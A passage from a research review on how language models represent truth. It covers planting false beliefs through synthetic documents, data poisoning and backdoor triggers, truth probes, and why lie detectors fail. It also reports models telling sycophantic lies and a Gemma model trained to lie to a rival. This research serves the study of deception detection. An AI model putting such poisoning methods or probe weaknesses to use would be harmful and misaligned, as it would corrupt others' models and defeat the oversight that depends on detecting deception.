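| Recent event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None, because the event is too recent |
| Older event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but not general knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge on closer inspection |
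| Blatant | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely a planted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. One sign of depth is that the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one. The fine-tuned models applied most planted claims in practical tasks, but applied the blatantly false ones less. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the models were asked direct questions, but much less well when the questions were indirect.

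The researchers also challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, by asking them to find the errors in a text that contained the planted claim, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns of debate. Plausible falsehoods mostly survived these challenges, and the fine-tuned models' replies often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. Blatant falsehoods held up less well. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, changed sides in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. One trace included the common advice of 350°F and still settled on 450°F.

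Finally, the researchers compared how the network internally represented the planted claims and known truths. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most blatant claims. A stricter test, on Llama 3.1 8B, searched for any direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from truths. It identified most of the falsehoods but missed all of the recent events and three of the five older events. Even where the test succeeds, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claim, because the test could have detected quirks in the synthetic documents, such as an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

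*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the models might still have been role-playing, and that confirming a planted belief is essentially as hard as confirming any other belief in a model. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple pretence. When they told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did so under direct questioning but pretended poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning.

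### How much protection earlier knowledge gives

On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well different falsehoods took hold. Earlier knowledge therefore makes a false claim harder to plant, but enough new text seems able to override it, and there is little sign that the model separately checks the claim and rejects it. Across several families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, planted claims took hold at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones.

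Planted claims usually began to take hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 false documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and blatantly false claims took hold more strongly with even more documents. The false documents came late in training and all agreed with each other, and no documents contradicted them. In an ordinary corpus, far more text supports a well-known fact, so these results don't mean that a few bad pages can displace it. The results are more worrying for obscure or recent subjects, where the model has little knowledge to check a claim against.

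Slocum and colleagues found that warning labels did surprisingly little to stop models from learning falsehoods in synthetic documents. They put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was there to make language models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts, and another notice called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened the models' belief only in the blatantly false claims. The models easily recognized the documents as false when asked, but this ability didn't limit what they learned from them.

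One instruction did prevent the false belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations that opened by telling it the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role without changing its normal answers. The same instruction at the top of documents, outside a conversation, weakened the planted claims but did not fully block them.

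The apparent credibility of the documents also mattered little. Replacing the people and institutions in them with famous ones, invented ones or none at all made no difference, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claims somewhat. Sources mattered more in the experiments on tags and newspaper styles, where they contradicted each other or had a record of being right or wrong. Here every document supported the same claim, so the model had less reason to distinguish between sources.

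### Effects on other facts

A planted falsehood may also affect how a model represents unrelated facts. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 models on synthetic documents supporting three blatant falsehoods. It used a truth probe on 40 simple statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The table gives the 8B model's average probe scores for the true and false statements, with 1 meaning true.

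| Further training | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False report of a new dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Claim that results in mathematics depend on location | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Dialogues about booking trips | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
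| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three falsehoods narrowed the gap, and in a 3B model it fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. The gap was still narrower after the probe was retrained on the fine-tuned models, so an outdated probe doesn't explain the change. The post concludes that exposure to false facts in particular makes truth and falsehood harder to separate. But the mathematics problems narrowed the gap more than the false baking instructions did, so some of the effect may come from training on any large body of unusual text, and 40 statements are too few to separate the two explanations.

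### Small amounts of tampered text

Two studies from 2025 give reasons to doubt that a huge corpus dilutes whatever bad text gets into it, as developers sometimes assume. Only one of them concerns factual claims. The other, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), examines backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. The number of tampered documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and their training data grew with them, so the tampered share of the data shrank. We can't infer from this how many documents it takes to overturn a known fact, because the rest of a corpus may contain thousands of pages that contradict a false claim but is unlikely to contain anything that contradicts a secret trigger.

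*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Misinformation that is 0.001% of the whole dataset could be a far larger share of the text on a particular treatment. If the dataset has only a handful of pages about a drug, a few false ones can make up most of what the model learns about it. A model that repeats claims in proportion to how often they appear in its training data will then repeat the false claim more often than the true one.

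## How a signal for true and false can form inside a network

The probes that Slocum and colleagues used on planted claims worked only because their models already represented true and false statements differently. The pretraining loss has no term for truth, so it isn't obvious why this difference exists. Researchers first found it by experiment and later proposed how predicting text could produce it.

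### What a probe reads

A language model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's output. These vectors are the activations that a probe reads. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. A token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so researchers usually study the vector at the end of a statement, which can include information from the whole statement.

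To build a probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false), runs the model on each one, and saves the final vector h from a chosen layer. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher then fits one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant b:

P(true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts the weights until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0, and the researcher then tests the probe on new statements. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, it is a truth direction. An even simpler way to find one is to average the vectors of the true statements and subtract the average of the false ones.

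A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so a high score suggests that the model has already computed most of the distinction between true and false. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by replacing the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and testing four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals. The probes' AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the pretrained one. A probe can also score well because true and false statements are worded differently. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore recommends comparing every probe with a baseline that uses only simple features of the input. When Garg applied this to four well-known probing studies, some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

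### The search for a truth direction

The need for labels limits what a probe can be used for, because people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that needs no labels. They relied on the logical fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

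Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. It then looks for weights that give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, while making this loss as small as possible:

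(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, which would be useless, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82%. This suggests that activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give. But the method sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, so Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever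 assignment was more accurate.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect a truth signal to form inside a model. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence is likely to describe this as an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it may be about the other planets. A model that registers whether the first sentence is true can therefore predict the next one better.

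"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" used 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities and chemical elements. The researchers trained a classifier on a model's activations for five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% with activations from OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT directly, with a few solved examples, gave about 54%. The classifier was a small neural network with several layers, so these results didn't show that truth corresponds to a single direction. It also did worse on 245 statements that OPT generated, reaching at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers adjusted the threshold for calling a statement true.

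A classifier like this might detect only how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, separated truth from probability using simple statements and their negations. For statements that a city is in a certain country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that Llama 2 70B gave the text. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets with this kind of negative correlation. Truth probes transferred much better. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary.

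Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They asked Llama 2 13B to label translations as true or false, and added a truth direction to its activations while it processed a false translation. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements true with the same confidence as true ones. They computed one direction from statements about cities and their negations by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and it scored 0.85. The direction from a standard fitted probe trained on the same statements scored only 0.33, although the probe classified the translations about equally well. Evidently a probe can be accurate without having found the direction that most affects the model's output. A direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 despite being a poor guide to truth, and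 this result remained unexplained.

Later studies found that truth directions vary between models and tasks. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed for all six topics in Llama 2 7B but worked for all six in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks.

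### Why tracking truth could improve prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues made Azaria and Mitchell's intuition precise with the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then predict that more will follow. The hypothesis resembles Joshi and colleagues' proposal about truthful personas, but it doesn't require truthful and untruthful writers to have different styles.

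For evidence, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked how certain it was that each event took place. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, the probability that both mentions in a pair were false would be about 0.00044. For pairs from the same article, it was 0.0009, about twice as high.

This is only indirect support, because such labels record whether an event happened, not whether the article is accurate. For example, a correct report that a strike did not take place contains an event labeled certain-false. The clustering is also weak, since when one mention in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises only from about 2% to about 4%.

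### A language of four-token texts

To test whether co-occurrence alone could produce a truth signal, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language with no style or topics. Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct; otherwise, both are random. Whether the first pair is true therefore almost perfectly predicts whether the second is.

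Suppose a network has memorized every correct attribute and now has to predict the last token. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over all the attributes. This is frequency matching again, and it has a cost in both kinds of text. In a correct text, the network loses log₂(1/ρ) bits by not being certain. In a random text, it loses an extra log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits, because it has reserved only a share of 1 − ρ for random attributes. A network that knows which kind of text it is reading avoids both costs, and the average saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

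H(ρ) = ρ × log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) × log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

The saving is 1 bit when ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.99, the network saves 0.014 bits on each correct text and 6.6 bits on each random one, so the average saving is about 0.08 bits. The network therefore still benefits from learning a truth signal when errors are rare, but much less. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many attributes, but it is very close with the 512 used in the main experiments.

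### How a mismatch becomes a signal

The simplest network in the study has a single attention layer, which adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector. This layer takes a plain average of that information. A normalization step then divides the vector by its length. Most language models contain similar steps.

After training, each token makes a contribution that links it to its partner. If we set all the learned coefficients to 1 and let each name stand for its own coordinate in the vector, the contributions are

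France → Paris − France  
Paris → France − Paris  
Rome → Italy − Rome

For "France, Paris", the contributions add up to zero because the attribute the network stored for France cancels the one in the text, and the subject cancels in the same way. For "France, Rome", nothing cancels, and the sum is Paris − France + Italy − Rome, so a mismatch leaves a longer vector.

A linear probe can't yet use this difference. The vectors for the false pairs "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris" have the same average as those for the true pairs "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome". Any weighted sum therefore gives both sets the same average score, so no threshold can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

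Normalization makes the separation possible. The vector at the attribute also has a coordinate of 1 for the token itself and another for its position in the text. Attention averages the two contributions, so the mismatch in a false pair adds a remainder of length 1. The vector's squared length is then 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length makes the position coordinate 1/√2 (about 0.71) for a true pair and 1/√3 (about 0.58) for a false one, so a probe can separate them using this coordinate alone.

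The same step changes how confident the network is about the last token. At the second subject, the vector contains the stored attribute for that subject. After a true first pair, the vector is shorter, so dividing by its length gives the stored attribute a higher score and more of the probability. After "France, Rome", the stored attribute and the leftover "Paris" have the same, lower score. The network then spreads its probability more widely, which is the right response when the last token is likely to be random.

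### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all parts of a one-layer network, including the attention, with ρ = 0.99. It memorized the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 texts. At that stage it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first pair was false. A probe began to separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 batches, or about a million texts, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false first pair. As in the simplified version, the probe worked only on activations taken after normalization.

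This order makes sense because the network can't detect a mismatch before it has stored the fact. The signal took longer to appear when errors were rarer, but it still emerged when only one text in a thousand was random. It never formed in the fully trained networks when there were no random texts. The researchers' analysis suggests that attention learns to ignore the first pair in that case, because the pair no longer helps predict the last token.

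The two phases also appeared in networks of up to nine layers that learned from English sentences about real people and places. Ravfogel and colleagues paired these sentences so that both were true or both were false. The result therefore shows that the process can work in ordinary language, but not that true statements appear together, and false ones together, often enough in ordinary text to cause it. Each network learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment didn't test whether one signal would cover several types.

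### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

Llama 3 8B, trained on ordinary text, behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones. When they shifted the activations at one layer toward the average for true statements, the correct answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This links the signal to the model's answers but doesn't show how the signal arose.

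They also tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its pretraining. Each test had four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe could distinguish true contexts from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context, measured by entropy.

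| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

In the pretrained models, the two phases overlap. The truth signal starts to grow while the model is still learning most of its facts, perhaps because a real corpus keeps introducing new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. These results support the idea that training a model to predict text encourages a truth signal to form more than they support the particular circuit, which the researchers present as one possible mechanism.

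### What the signal marks as true

In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject. Even at ρ = 0.5, any particular wrong attribute follows a given subject only about once in a thousand texts, because the errors are spread over 512 attributes. The circuit therefore detects disagreement with the most frequent answer in the training data, whether or not that answer is right. If most texts gave Rome as the capital of France, the network would store Rome, and "Paris" would produce the mismatch.

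Random errors also don't cover the harder case Krestnikov studied, in which the false answers all follow one rule. A network that stores facts this way would presumably also store a consistent falsehood that appeared often enough. That would fit the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose probes usually classified planted claims as true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, since simple, uncontroversial statements can't show whether a direction tracks truth or common belief.

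True claims that sound false, and popular misconceptions, can help separate truth from plausibility. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the open model OLMo 3 labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The models' ability to answer by truth instead of plausibility rose and fell sharply during pretraining, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The test measured answers, not activations, so the models could still have had a steadier internal signal.

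## How far the internal truth signal can be trusted

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a probe trained on labeled statements may detect something other than truth. To avoid disputes over labels, researchers choose settled facts, which are usually also commonly believed, easy to verify online and repeated in textbooks. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would score about as well on them as one that detected truth. If the labelers shared a popular mistake, a probe for common belief could score better than one for truth.

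### Probes that mishandled the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found such a stand-in for truth in practice. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, and these classified statements about science with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. On negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would have scored about 18%, so the negation did affect these probes' output, but far too little. Training the probes further on the original science statements and 550 labeled negations about companies raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53% and 60%.

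The method of Burns and colleagues, which needs no labels, did no better. On pairs of plain and negated statements, it met its own consistency test almost perfectly, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest result its scoring rule allows. In two of the three layers tested, the probe scored nearly every plain statement close to 1 and nearly every negated one close to 0, so it had detected the negation despite the averaging step meant to hide it.

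A better way of hiding the grammar might fix that failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that consistency can't single out truth in any case. The method relies on the fact that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. The same is true of many other properties:

P(true and commonly believed) + P(false or not commonly believed) = 1

A probe for common belief can therefore pass the test too.

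Even an accurate probe might not show what the model treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster predicts prices well by reversing the uncle's tips. These predictions depend on the uncle's advice, but he doesn't believe them or use them to invest.

### What would count as a belief

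Levinstein and Herrmann disagree with critics who think the search for beliefs is misguided because a language model only predicts sequences of words. They argue that a training objective doesn't determine how a network meets it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, for example, and people track the truth about many things because it helps them reproduce. Experiments could test whether language models also track the truth, provided that researchers agree on what to look for.

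*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal signal should meet to count as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right about facts the model should know | Other properties coincide with truth on settled facts |
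| Coherence | The signal roughly obeys logic and probability, covers combined statements, and survives rewording | Common belief and similar properties can be coherent too |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the signal works across subjects | Truth directions can differ even between plain and negated statements |
| Use | The model relies on the signal, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | The effect of a belief depends on the model's aims, which may be unknown |

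Coherence is the only one of these that researchers can test without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent signal must not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Researchers have to intervene on the signal to test use. If they push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, a model that relies on the signal should give worse advice about going out in the rain. Marks and Tegmark used a similar intervention to change Llama 2 13B's verdicts on translations.

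The accuracy condition is awkward for a model that has learned from false text. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's conclusions be reasonable given its evidence, since developers control that evidence and could fill it with falsehoods. They kept accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain successful performance, but they allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially prepared data. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false facts are an example. When a probe marked a planted claim as true, it may have been right about the model, but it was wrong about the world. Detecting lies depends on the probe being right about the model, but removing false claims from training data requires it to be right about the world.

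### Typos, word order and translation

The coherence condition requires that rewording a statement not change its score. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They altered statements and question-answer pairs from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, reordering the words to imitate Yoda from Star Wars, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish. They used the model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is on average under the model, to estimate how much each version differed from the training text.

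The researchers trained new probes on every altered version. A probe trained only on clean English may fail on misspelled English because its weights no longer fit the model's activations, even if the model still separates true statements from false ones. Retraining removes that explanation, so a low score is better evidence that the separation has weakened.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.98 across all four datasets, and at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements. The AUC fell as the text became less like training text, and so did the results of asking the model directly whether each statement was true. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so a correct answer to a benchmark question doesn't mean that the model's knowledge is robust. Scores for sociology and marketing held up well, while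 those for world history started high and dropped sharply. The model's familiarity with a topic's text didn't explain which topics held up.

Larger models were not clearly better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost accuracy faster than any other model when the probe was a small neural network, but its answers to direct questions were slightly more robust than those of smaller Llamas.

Two of the changes don't fit the general pattern. Translation weakened the separation considerably without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation, though errors by the translation program may have contributed. Negation did no harm once the researchers had retrained the probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found was in the trained probes, not in the model's representations. Heavy typos are a harsh test, since a badly misspelled name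 may leave too little information for any reader to recognize it. Even so, web text is full of misspellings and machine translation, and a probe developed on clean sentences would have to handle both.

### One truth direction or many

Rewording leaves the subject and the task unchanged. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) varied the task instead. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset also worked on the others. In most other cases, a probe applied to a different dataset did much worse than one trained on that dataset.

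The probes also relied on different parts of the network's activations. The researchers trained versions with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so that each probe used only some of the 3,584 activation values. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the selected values overlapped. A probe trained on six tasks at once didn't work well on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes.

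Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a general truth direction may exist even if a probe fails to transfer to other subjects. A probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of general and subject-specific directions, and the subject-specific part can make it less accurate on other subjects. They propose that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality.

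To test this, they wrote five kinds of statements: true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and in an ethical sense, meaning that most people would accept the behavior as right. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. This is broader agreement than Azizian and colleagues found, perhaps because the statements were short and similar in form, and because the probes judged prepared statements instead of the model's own attempts at different tasks.

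The same probes failed almost completely on two kinds of lie. The first was the sycophantic lie, which is told to please the user. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user who claimed an expert background had endorsed a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUC of about 0.55, barely above chance.

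The second test told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues reasoned that a user who gives this instruction expects false statements, so they counted the true ones as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so the instruction seems to have disrupted whatever they had been detecting.

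Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, and it did well on every one, including both kinds of lie, so a general direction exists, at least for the cases they collected. When they removed it from the activations and trained again, they found further general directions at right angles to the first. After removing several of these, they found directions that worked for one subject and were close to chance on the rest.

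They also questioned the usual way of comparing probes, which is to measure the angle between their lists of weights. The angle counts every weight equally, but the activations in this experiment varied mostly along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192. Two probes can therefore be far apart in angle even if they differ only along directions where the activations hardly vary. When the researchers weighted the comparison by how much the activations varied, similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, up from 56%. So the nearly perpendicular probes of Azizian and colleagues are weaker evidence for separate truth signals than they appear, although the probes' failures to transfer are still evidence for them.

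The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues tested their general probe on kinds of statements included in its training data, whereas Azizian and colleagues held one task out of training. A direction that works for seven tasks is of little help with an eighth if finding the right direction requires labeled examples of the eighth. Ying and colleagues draw the same lesson, warning that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

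The general direction also did poorly on the condition of use. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along different truth directions and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Subject-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, which came closest to uniformity, narrowed it by 0.07. These shifts changed the ratio of the two probabilities by only a few percent, and they mostly affected questions on which the model already favored the right answer. Most of the directions that helped worked only for their own subjects. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with features of sycophancy, which don't help with factual questions.

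*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions directly and reaches a more favorable conclusion. It reports that large models are strongly sensitive to truth, that steering along probe directions reliably changes their behavior, and that varied training data gives directions that are consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The steering results of the two studies are compatible, because changing a model's behavior is easier than making its answers more accurate.

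Post-training seems to cause part of the difficulty in detecting sycophantic lies. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, compared with 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe developed on a base model may therefore need retesting, and perhaps retraining, after the developer turns the model into an assistant.

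### Statements the model knows nothing about

All these probes sort statements into true and false. But a model has no basis for judging a claim either way if the claim is about something that never appeared in its training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore adds a third category. It counts a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and neither if both fall short.

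One study tested 16 open models on real and invented statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. The invented ones included "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. A score of 0.5 would also have been ambiguous, because it can mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor at reading it.

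Their replacement uses three probes, one each for true, false and neither, and a rule that combines the scores. It looks for the most informative tokens in the final part of a statement, rather than reading only the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia", because the sentence can't be judged true or false before that word appears. A calibration step then returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. A set with two or three labels indicates uncertainty.

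Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a distinct signal for the third category. They also found that the signals for truth and falsehood aren't exact opposites, so evidence against "true" isn't automatically evidence for "false". In some settings, common probes did worse than asking the model directly. Invented names are unusual strings of letters, so the third signal may partly reflect strange words instead of missing knowledge. The labels also still come from people. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for classifying it that way, so a probe trained on that label is partly fitted to the labeler's knowledge.

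### Why a failing probe can mislead

A low score is as hard to interpret as a high one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time.

A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 when tested on conversations with rivals. This is what we should expect if the probe detects the answer the game requires rather than the true value. The two are always the same with an ally, so the training labels can't determine which one the probe detects. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that follows the required answer will rank almost every case backward. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth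 or had stopped representing it. The probe's output is still informative, since reversing it would give an AUC of 0.994.

Jayabahu next trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, labeled with the true value. It scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true value could still be read from them. However, this probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels.

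Retraining a probe can also create differences by itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes, the first trained under one system prompt and the second under another. Both were 100% accurate on conversations with allies under the second prompt, but on conversations with rivals they scored 0.986 and 0.080, although the model and test cases were identical. Haller and colleagues retrained a probe for each version of the text, so this effect slightly complicates their method. However, they tested their probes on the same kind of labels they trained them on, so it is less likely to explain their results.

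The game is small, and its prompt states the secret value outright, so the successful probe may just have read a stored copy. None of the models lied reliably when they had to infer the value. Jayabahu claims only that the information was recoverable, not that the model believed or used it. The experiment still measures the problem Levinstein and Herrmann raised, using two properties that coincide in training but diverge completely in the test.

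### What is true and what sounds true

Wen and colleagues tested whether OLMo 3 learns to answer by what is true or by what sounds true. They first gave obvious examples to the model, which fit both rules equally well because easy statements that are true also sound true. They then tested it on 287 surprising truths and 277 common misconceptions. The two rules give different answers on these claims, so accuracy shows which one the model picked up.

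The sharp swings in accuracy during pretraining were therefore switches between the two rules. Wen and colleagues saw similar jumps in other tests where a shallow pattern competed with the real task. In one test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on. The 32-billion-parameter model solved the next sum 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

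The steady scores on ordinary benchmarks rule out general measurement noise. An unlucky last training step doesn't explain the jumps either, since one more step barely changed the results. Averaging the parameters of five saved versions reduced the swings in the sums test but didn't remove them. The researchers think that general and shallow solutions to a task compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment on the sums, they could push the model toward either solution by choosing its data, but they didn't try this for truth. Larger models used the general solution more often but still returned to the shallow one on harder tasks.

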